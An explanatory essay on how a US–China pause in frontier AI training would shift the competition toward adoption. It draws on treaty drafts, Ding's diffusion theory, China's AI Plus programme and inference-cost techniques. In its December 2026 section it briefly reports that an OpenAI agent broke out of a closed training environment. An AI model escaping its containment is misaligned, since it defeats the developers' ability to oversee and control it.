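# AI Adoption and the US–China Balance During a Pause in Frontier Training

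## What a training pause would stop and what it would leave running

A training pause is an agreement to stop training AI models more capable than those that already exist, while existing models stay in use. It would have to start with the United States and China, where most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are developed. No mutual pause exists as of December 2026, so claims about how one would change the balance between the two countries are inferences from proposed terms, how each country uses AI today and how earlier technologies spread.

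People usually think of the US–China AI rivalry as a race to train the best model. A pause is meant to stop that race, which would leave each country with roughly the models it had when the pause began. The agreement's terms would determine what each country could then do with those models, and proposals differ a good deal on which activities to forbid.

### From training to everyday use

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, and frontier models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, a developer runs a huge amount of text through the model on thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same parameters further so that the model follows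 instructions, works through hard problems or declines dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is post-training on a narrower set of examples, and customers often do it themselves. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on its own claims files.

When training ends, the model's parameters stay fixed and it can be run to do work, which is called inference. Training and inference both use computing capacity, or compute, and they largely compete for the same chips.

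A model on its own does little for a business or a ministry. Someone has to build software that gives it instructions, access to the right documents and tools it can operate, and that checks its output. Adoption means that a person, firm or agency decides to use the product and keeps using it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across a whole economy or state. A training pause would stop pretraining and some post-training, but the rest of the process could in principle continue.

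### Halting larger training runs

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would hold AI capability down, possibly for decades. They set the limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that go into a training run:

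- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For further training of a model that predates the agreement, the ceiling is lower, at 10²³.

These limits are the drafters' guesses and open to negotiation, but they are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid another training run that size.

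A limit on training operations alone would not stop capability from growing, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. On that trend, a training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ of today's operations after *t* years, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ after five. That is about 24 times the 10²⁵ mark, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making those chips.

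The drafters argue that a pause could stop training and leave inference running, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does. Inspectors could restrict a data centre's cabling so that it can run a chatbot but not train its successor. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility.

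*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo heads, begins with a shorter halt. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their compute and all new training runs stop worldwide, probably with checks that chips are running only inference. Training resumes after long negotiations, and frontier companies must publish their algorithms. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan also calls for "diffusing" AI broadly, which here means letting several companies in several countries reach comparable capability, not spreading the use of AI through an economy.

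In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, sketch a version for the United States alone. They suggest that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all of their compute to run inference for outside customers, as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

### Capping capability

A cap limits how capable a model may be, regardless of how its developer achieves that capability. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed one on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to keep people in charge while companies continue to build smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and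 that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They did name a yardstick, perplexity, which their chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward a week earlier in a call for industry-wide limits that Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

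perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability means setting a minimum perplexity.

A cap on training and a halt would affect the two countries very differently. Under a cap, a laboratory that is behind may keep training until it reaches the limit, whereas a halt on large runs roughly freezes the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Even so, Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

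### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it, though Lifland and colleagues use the word more loosely and count a temporary pause as one form of it. Its best-known advocate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, opposes a pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan begins with giving evaluators employee-like access inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible.

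Amodei (2026) was blunter in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself.

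Lifland and colleagues suggest rules that are more mechanical. One would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after its training ended.

### What each design permits

The entries for the cap and for pacing are mostly inferences. A cap on a score restricts only activities that affect the score, and Amodei's principles concern how companies develop models more than how customers use them.

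| Activity | Halt, as drafted by Scher and colleagues | Cap, as proposed by OpenAI | Pacing, as proposed by Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Free below 10²² FLOP, under inspection up to 10²³, illegal above | Yes, while the score stays within the limit | Yes |
| Better software around a model | Yes, though research into new inference methods may be off limits | Yes; perplexity does not register it | Yes |
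| Cheaper inference | Only in part: no research into more efficient chips | Yes | Yes |
| Military use of existing models | Yes, with lighter inspection of sensitive sites | Neither of the two principles restricts it | None of the five principles is aimed at it |

The limits on fine-tuning would hardly affect ordinary firms. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the level at which inspection begins. The limits would constrain AI developers, who use far more compute in post-training to make an existing model markedly better.

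The limits on software are less clear. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting, and other methods that don't change a model's parameters, from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. They also permit and encourage research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation. Yet their commentary on the research ban covers algorithms for inference as well as for training. A hospital's scheduling assistant would be allowed, but a general method for getting much more out of any model by running it longer might be banned.

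Cheaper inference matters more for the spread of AI, and the halt is the design that restricts it most. Factories could keep making existing types of AI chips under supervision, but the coalition's governing council could limit annual output. The draft would also create a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members. If the United States signed it as written, its current policy of withholding advanced chips from China would be hard to maintain. Amodei's plan, by contrast, keeps the export controls. Two agreements that both slow training could therefore leave China with very different amounts of compute for running models.

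Armed forces would keep their existing models under any of these designs. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive facilities to have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, but would still require proof that no forbidden training happens there. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) comes closest to limiting military use. Its staged path towards the treaty begins with a joint promise by the two governments not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

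A training pause that began now would probably also have to control the use of existing models for AI research, while leaving their use in factories, offices and ministries alone. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to advance AI research much by themselves, and warned that controls on inference would also be needed for models that could. Their premise about existing models has since weakened. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

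### Where things stand in December 2026

The word "pacing" came into wider use in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for deliberate pacing, but did not call for a halt.

Companies have since slowed some of their own work. According to Constantin, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident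 caused the delay. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. These are short, voluntary interruptions by single companies, and neither company has stopped selling its existing models.

There is much less between the governments. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Within two days, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run newspaper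 *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Beijing was rejecting a slowdown on Amodei's terms. In the reported remarks, Guo urged all parties to work together on AI and left open whether China would slow its own laboratories under some other arrangement. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier compute. President Trump showed no more appetite for a slowdown. The day before Guo spoke, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for his administration to step in.

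Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House nevertheless moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline is an early measure even by the standards of people who want a treaty, since MIRI's staged path puts secure channels between officials before any negotiation over limits on training.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A mutual pause would remove much of the worry about China catching up, but American and Chinese firms, ministries and armies would still have capable models and years of work ahead in putting them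 to use. Some scholars, notably Jeffrey Ding, argue that such use determines national power more than invention does. A mutual pause would therefore raise the questions of whether competition would shift to the use of existing models and which country would gain.

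## Why some scholars rank adoption above invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition over AI. In ECIPE's podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he explained that the countries that came out ahead had always led in spreading a general-purpose technology (one that improves many industries once they reorganise around it) through their own economies. He concluded that they had not always led in invention. His Oxford thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), contains an early version of the argument, which he developed in 2024 in an article in *International Studies Quarterly* and a prize-winning book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

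*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a journal roundtable to which Ding replied, points out that the idea has older roots. In 1958 the economist Albert Hirschman recommended investing in industries with many links to the rest of the economy. Ding added a theory of which great power gains, and why.

He tries to explain only how technology shifts economic power when it does, not everything that makes a country powerful, so his claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. He defines a great power as a country whose economy is both large and efficient. He focuses most on productivity because it sustains long-run growth, and because countries have tended to gain economic leadership first and later turn it into military and diplomatic influence.

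### How a technology becomes a national advantage

Ding writes in *Research*, a page of abstracts of his work, that a general-purpose technology has three characteristics: it keeps improving, it is useful in a great many industries, and it depends on complementary inventions. The need for complementary inventions makes it slow to spread. At first a few industries adopt the technology, often as a direct replacement for what they had. Inventors then develop the equipment that makes it useful elsewhere, while schools and workshops train people to install and adapt it. Firms in one industry after another reorganize their work, and productivity across the economy rises only when many of them have done so, which can be decades after the original invention.

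Electricity is the standard example. A steam-age factory had one central engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Factory owners who electrified early kept much of that layout and used electric power to drive machines in groups. Intensive use came later, when engineers gave each machine its own drive and reorganised the factory floor to suit. Electrification also had to wait for central generating stations and steam turbines to supply the current. Ding estimates that the electric dynamo took about four decades to raise productivity across the American economy.

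Countries differ in how well they manage this process, an ability Ding calls diffusion capacity. He thinks analysts neglect it because they can much more easily measure innovation capacity, the ability to produce new technology, by looking at research spending, star scientists and patents. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview recorded in 2023, he described a direct measure of diffusion: the time from when a technology reaches 1% adoption in an early sector to when the median industry reaches 50%. Few countries have such data, so he has also used stand-ins, such as cloud computing adoption and the strength of links between universities and companies. China ranks much lower on these than on innovation, a gap he calls its "diffusion deficit".

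The Soviet Union is his example of a country that was good at inventing technology but slow to adopt it widely. It spent heavily on research, produced many science doctorates, and could concentrate its efforts on a mission such as Sputnik. But central planning slowed the spread of new methods between industries, as a CIA report noted in 1969, and the country never computerised at scale.

Many things affect diffusion capacity, including infrastructure and the resistance of established interests. Ding concentrates on ordinary engineering skills, partly because he regards a shortage of skilled people as one of the biggest obstacles to adoption and partly because skills are easier to compare across industries. Mechanisation, electrification and the computer each gave rise to a new discipline (mechanical engineering, electrical engineering and computer science), and in his view the number of competent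 people who learned it mattered more than how brilliant the best of them were.

In AI, Ding's average engineer takes an existing model, perhaps fine-tunes it on specialised data, and adapts it to one company's problem. Because this job doesn't involve training frontier models, almost all of the work could continue during a training pause.

### The theory he argues against

The conventional account is leading-sector theory. It goes back to the economist Walt Rostow, and historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised it, according to a book review from the IMF (2024). In this account, a breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, and one country dominates it because it has the best inventors and keeps their methods from leaking abroad. The near-monopoly profits it earns while its rivals are still learning soon lift it above them. In the usual telling, cotton textiles lifted Britain this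 way, chemicals made Germany a challenger, and consumer electronics made Japan one.

Ding told ECIPE that the two theories differ in four ways:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Almost at once | After decades |
| Where a country gains its advantage | In inventing a product or selling it first | In spreading the technology across its economy |
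| Where growth occurs | In one or two new industries | In many industries, old and new |
| What institutions should do | Cultivate the best talent and protect secrets | Train large numbers of engineers |

These differences can be tested against history. British productivity should have risen early and mostly in textiles if cotton made Britain rich, but late and in many trades at once if Ding is right. He asks the same questions about each of his three cases, and also considers whether military threats or differences between types of capitalism better explain the outcome.

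### Three industrial revolutions

Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands between the late eighteenth century and about 1840. Inventions in cotton spinning do not explain this timing well. Productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024). Ding attributes Britain's rise mainly to cheap iron, which he told The Wire China made early mechanisation possible.

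Ding argues that Britain's main advantage was its supply of competent mechanics, many of whom learned at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. He thinks the thousands of people who could put a machine to work in a mill or a mine mattered more than James Watt. The obvious alternative explanation is Britain's abundant coal, but he answers that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery began to spread.

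The second case runs from 1870 to the First World War. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the most science-based industry of the time, and Americans went to German universities for their doctorates in chemistry. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did. Ding credits the American system of manufactures, in which machine tools made interchangeable parts. The system spread across many industries, including sewing machines and bicycles. Land-grant universities, endowed by the government to teach practical subjects, trained mechanical engineers all over the country.

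Even in chemistry, the Americans gained by spreading techniques. Schools such as MIT built the discipline of chemical engineering around general processes like crystallisation, and its graduates applied these processes in petroleum, food preservation and other industries. Some scholars use this case to argue that a country can lead the most advanced industry of its day and still miss the larger economic gains from adoption.

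Japan's case matters most to the argument because the shift in power many people expected did not happen. By the 1980s Japan had taken much of the world market in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. In one poll late in the decade, more Americans saw Japan than the Soviet Union as a threat to national security. Leading-sector theory implies that Japan should then have taken the economic lead. Instead, its total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) reached about 90% of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s.

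Ding documents a gap in computer use between the two countries that widened over the same decade, and he attributes it to Japan's shortage of software engineers. Japan built centres of excellence at some universities, but it did not train programmers widely and took in few from abroad. American universities were freer to create a new curriculum, and immigrants filled many of the places. In their joint review for the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen say the case strongly supports Ding because it distinguishes success in new industries from wide diffusion.

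### The statistical test

Three case studies of great powers cannot show that the mechanism is general, so *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* adds a statistical chapter that the thesis did not have. The chapter compares a much wider range of countries, rich and emerging, from 1995 to 2020, and examines the relationship between their capacity to train software engineers and how far they computerised. Gao (2025), reviewing the book, reports that the results support the theory.

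The chapter's results support one part of Ding's theory, the step from engineering skills to wide use of computers. The step from wide use to national power still rests on the three cases. Causation could also run partly the other way, because a country with many computers has more reason to train software engineers. Gao, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reads the chapter as evidence that Chinese vocational education is particularly good at spreading technology, which does not fit easily with Ding's low ranking of China.

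### From the theory to a training pause

Ding's theory is about open competition, so applying it to a pause is an inference. At present, an economic gap could open between the United States and China because one country has better models or because it makes better use of the models it has. A halt on large training runs would roughly freeze the difference in models. The difference in diffusion capacity would remain, and it should account for more of any gap that opened afterwards.

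Some evidence suggests that countries with similar access to technology can still fare very differently. A 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which Ding cites, found that innovations now spread faster between leading firms in different countries, but that the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies has grown.

Ding argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, decides the outcome whether or not anyone is still inventing. If so, a pause would change the US–China balance less than it seems to, because adoption always mattered more than the race to train the best model. Someone who gives invention more weight should expect a larger effect.

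The history is also an imperfect guide to a halt, because a general-purpose technology is supposed to keep improving. Computers became much faster and cheaper while businesses were learning to use them, and each improvement made them worth buying for more users. No case in the book involves a technology whose core stopped improving by agreement. Under a halt, AI models would barely change, and uses that need a more capable model would have to wait. Pacing or a loose cap would be closer to the historical pattern, but the United States and China could then also keep competing over models, so diffusion would not stand out as it would under a halt.

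### Three cases and the benefit of hindsight

Daniel Drezner, another contributor to the roundtable, finds the history persuasive but complains that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure which new technology is general-purpose until it has transformed the economy. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country might need quite different institutions to spread it. Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess in advance, for example by counting the patent classes in which a technology's vocabulary appears.

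Hindsight affects the historical cases as well. Gao complains that leading sectors and general-purpose technologies sometimes overlap in the book, and the thesis has the same problem. For the first industrial revolution, Ding lists iron and steam among the candidates for both categories, so Britain's success with iron isn't enough to show which category explains its rise. The case depends on showing, from economic data more than 150 years old, that the gains came late and reached many industries.

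David Kang, also in the roundtable, objects to the Japanese case. He argues that Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was only about a third of America's (Ding corrects this to about half). China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American GDP with a quarter of the output per person. Kang also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform for its long stagnation, in which the economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019.

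Ding answers that size is not enough without efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. He writes that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%, whereas China's total GDP is now around 65% of America's and its productivity is further behind than Japan's was. The two Japanese figures are hard to reconcile, because a country with half of America's population and 85% of its GDP per person would have a little over 40% of its total GDP. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen of those years, so how close Japan came, and how China compares, depends a good deal on how one converts the currencies.

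Ding's reply also doesn't answer Kang's point about reform. He had told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall too. Slow computerisation was probably one cause among several, so the book's most important case is a weaker test than it first appears.

### Slow effects, and only on growth

Drezner points out that if these processes take decades, a shift in power is under way long before anyone can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding accepts that this is hard for policymakers but suggests they can at least avoid doing damage, for instance by not turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

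A training pause raises the same problem of timing. If a treaty lasted decades, as the one Scher and colleagues drafted might, differences in diffusion capacity would have time to show up in national output. A stopgap lasting months would end before most firms had changed how they work, so Ding's evidence has almost no bearing on it.

AI might spread faster than electricity did. Ding conceded to ChinaTalk that his expectation that this would take several decades may be "a bit outdated" for software, though he noted that studies of computing had found only a modest speed-up. He dates the current form of AI from 2012, when a deep-learning program won an image-recognition contest. In his ECIPE interview, he said he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI earliest. He made that forecast before AI progress accelerated in 2026.

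The theory also concerns economic growth, which is only one part of the balance between two countries. Ding has written with Allan Dafoe about how general-purpose technologies change armed forces, and he expects those effects to be broad and delayed too, but a war could start before they appear. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested that a country that expects to lose a long productivity contest might start a war to cut it short, and Ding agreed.

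### Where invention and adoption meet

Invention and diffusion are hard to separate in practice. In all three of Ding's cases, the winning country had done much of the inventing in the technology he considers decisive. British ironmasters developed many of the methods that made iron cheap, American armouries and workshops did much to develop interchangeable manufacture, and American firms and laboratories pioneered much of computing. Germany and Japan were strong in other fields, so the cases show that leading the wrong industry is not enough. They give less support to the idea that a country could fall well behind in the right technology and still win by using it better, which is what China would have to do if a pause preserved an American lead.

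American chemical engineering comes closest to such an example because it put German science to wide use, but it depended on that science being available to learn. Diffusion also feeds invention because users find faults, pay for improvements and discover new applications. A halt would interrupt much of that exchange because developers could not use what they learn from customers to train a better model.

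Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and so might drive its own diffusion. Ding's argument depends on a shortage of engineers who can adapt a technology to each workplace. If existing models can do much of that work, a country with fewer trained people would be at less of a disadvantage, and access to compute could limit adoption more than the shortage of engineers does. Wei and Solingen think Ding also concentrates too much on domestic institutions and too little on dependence on foreign suppliers. This dependence matters a great deal for a pause because the terms of the pause would help determine how many American chips China could buy.

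The theory is least definite about which institutions spread a technology well. Wei and Solingen say that Ding infers good institutions from good results. Ding grants that the institutions have changed form from one revolution to the next, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, and says that only their function of broadening engineering knowledge and making it systematic has stayed the same. He suspects that decentralised countries do this better because they can respond sooner when employers need new skills.

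Gao questions whether diffusion has to work through civilian institutions. He cites Portuguese navigation instruments in the sixteenth century and Argentina's nuclear programme under Perón, where the state or the armed forces spread the technology themselves, and suggests that authoritarian governments may have shortcuts that Ding's framework leaves out. But both technologies are narrow, and a government that can push one project through may still struggle to change how thousands of ordinary firms work.

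## The case that China would gain

American companies build the best AI models and have far more money to spend on them. The Chinese government has put more of its effort into getting AI used, and China has a far larger manufacturing workforce to use it. A halt on large training runs would stop the competition to build better models, in which the United States leads, but would let the competition to adopt AI continue, and China has been preparing for that one. If Ding is right that national power depends more on using new technology than on inventing it, China would gain from a halt.

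China would gain from a pause only if two conditions hold. Existing Chinese models must be good enough for most of what firms and ministries want, so that a frozen American lead does China little harm. China must also be better than the United States at spreading AI, not just more eager to do it. The fullest versions of this argument address today's competition, in which both countries keep training, rather than a pause.

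### Several races, or one that China is winning

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes the most careful version of this case in *China is running multiple AI races*. He argues that American companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, while Chinese developers compete to get more out of scarce chips and memory, to spread their models widely, mostly by publishing the weights, and to build AI into physical products. These products include cars with voice assistants, delivery vehicles, robots, and phones that can order a meal by operating other apps. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing capacity.

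In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) acknowledged that Chinese models were still several months or more behind, that American companies earned much more from theirs, and that Waymo and Tesla led the world in self-driving. He added that the United States would be clearly ahead if computing power and the pursuit of AGI were all that mattered. A training pause would interrupt the race to AGI, though American companies would keep their computing power.

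Klaassen and McDonald (2026) make a bolder case in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They argue that large-scale deployment and public trust will decide the competition, and that China may be years ahead on both. As evidence of deployment, they cite China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and the use of DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. For trust, they cite a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, in which 72% of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

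This evidence only weakly supports the conclusion. A port can automate its cranes without a language model, and a count of hospitals doesn't show how often doctors use the software or whether patients do better. The trust gap is more relevant, because workers who distrust a system will find ways to avoid using it. But Klaassen and McDonald want Western governments to win trust through independent testing and worker protections, and a pause might give those governments time to do that.

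JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, describes an American bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet that wide use, low cost and integration into physical systems will matter more. The bank concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but that this lead is narrower and more fragile than most people think, and that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

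Chan thinks the two countries are aiming at different things. Klaassen and McDonald think China is already ahead in deployment, which they think matters most, and the bank thinks China is behind but catching up. A pause looks best for China if Klaassen and McDonald are right, because it would protect China's existing lead. The benefit is smaller on the bank's view, because it lists hardware and finance among the main American strengths, and American companies could use both to run models as well as to train them.

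### AI Plus

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for putting AI to work across the economy and the state. China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which the country's cabinet released in August 2025, covers six fields:

- science and technology, from biomanufacturing and quantum technology to the social sciences;
- industry, including farming and services as well as manufacturing;
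- consumption, meaning AI in consumer services and products;
- people's livelihoods, which takes in jobs, education and health care;
- governance, from government paperwork and public tenders to policing and disaster response;
- global cooperation, including help for developing countries to build up their own AI.

The best-known target is for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China also aims to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council does not say whether the 70% refers to people, households, firms, devices sold or something else. The smart devices it wants to promote include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get a long way towards 70% as people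 replace their old phones, even if firms don't change how they work. In Ding's theory, productivity rises only when firms make such changes.

The programme is more specific about its methods than its targets. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates it, and each region adapts it to local conditions. The State Council promises public funding, government purchasing and long-term state investment. It also plans national "pilot bases", where companies in the same industry can share platforms for developing and testing applications, and it wants rules that allow for failed trials.

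*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, posted in January 2026 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies, applies the programme to factories. The agencies encourage local governments to give companies vouchers for compute and models. They ask large firms owned by the central government to try AI first and to open their operations as test sites. High-tech and economic development zones are to deploy new products on a large scale. By 2027, the agencies want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical uses for other firms to copy, and 1,000 companies to serve as examples.

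One part of the plan fits unusually well with Ding's account of how technology spreads. The ministries want to build up service companies that "understand AI and know industry" and can fine-tune models, organise data and secure systems for manufacturers. These companies would employ the average engineers whom Ding considers decisive. If the policy works, it would reduce the diffusion deficit he sees in China. The government's belief that it needs such a policy is also some evidence that the deficit is real.

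Most of the government's announcements in 2026 are further plans. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the government promised in its annual work report in March to expand AI Plus, speed up the use of devices and agents, and encourage large-scale commercial use in key industries. The most relevant result is the number of people using generative AI, which reached 602 million, or 42.8% of the population, by December 2025, according to official statistics reported by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. That share had risen by 25.2 percentage points in a year. But the count includes anyone who uses a chatbot or image generator for any purpose, so it can't show whether firms are becoming more productive.

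The manufacturing targets have a similar weakness. Officials can certify 1,000 agents and 1,000 model enterprises on schedule whether or not output per worker rises, and a firm that receives a voucher has a reason to report that it uses AI. Data centres offer some evidence that Chinese campaigns can outpace real use. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of the centres may be idle, and blames a shortage of advanced AI servers. The 80% figure is an upper bound from March 2025, before a large rise in demand for AI. It also concerns the supply of computing rather than firms' use of it, so it is only indirect evidence that firms are adopting AI in name only.

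Robots are the best evidence that China's government can do more than set targets. China adopted a national robotics strategy about ten years ago, and its factories now install more robots than those of all other countries combined. But buying a robot is simpler than reorganising an office around an AI agent, and officials can count robots more easily than they can check whether an agent is doing useful work.

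### Free models and cheap answers

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. A company that uses one pays no licence fee. It can run the model on its own computers, which keeps its data in-house, or choose among competing cloud providers. MIIT's plan promotes "all-in-one machines", servers with a Chinese model already installed, which suit factories with no AI staff.

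The cost of running a model also depends on how much computing each answer takes. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek's sparse attention makes long documents cheaper to process by letting the model focus on part of the text.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its numbers less precisely. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At 8 bits per parameter the same model needs 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 35.

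In a simple version, the software divides the parameters into small blocks and chooses a step size *s* for each block. It replaces each parameter *w* with the nearest whole number of steps,

*q* = round(*w*/*s*),

and uses *s* × *q* in place of *w* when the model runs. With a step size of 0.1, for example, a parameter of 0.234 is stored as 2 and comes back as 0.2. The error is at most half a step, as long as *w* falls within the range the format can hold. Four bits allow only 16 different values of *q*, so the steps have to be coarse. Besides saving memory, this often makes the model faster, because a chip generating text can spend more time fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic with them.

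Brookings describes Alibaba's Qwen models as halving memory use through quantization with no loss of performance, but Chan's testimony cites research in which extremely low precision made models worse. The Chinese start-up Moonshot partly avoids this problem by applying quantization during training, so that its Kimi-K2-Thinking model is already adapted to 4 bits. American companies and chipmakers also use low-precision formats, but Chan argues that Chinese developers depend more on the savings because they have less compute.

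In JPMorganChase's reading, the Chinese strategy rests on the idea that, in most real uses, a model 90% as capable and much cheaper will beat a frontier model that fewer customers can afford. The bank offers no test of the 90% figure. The idea is probably right for sorting customer complaints or drafting routine letters, but small differences build up on long tasks. If one mistake ruins a 20-step job, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job about 82% of the time, while a model that is right 95% of the time will finish it only about 36% of the time. Checking the weaker model's work could easily cost more than its lower price saves.

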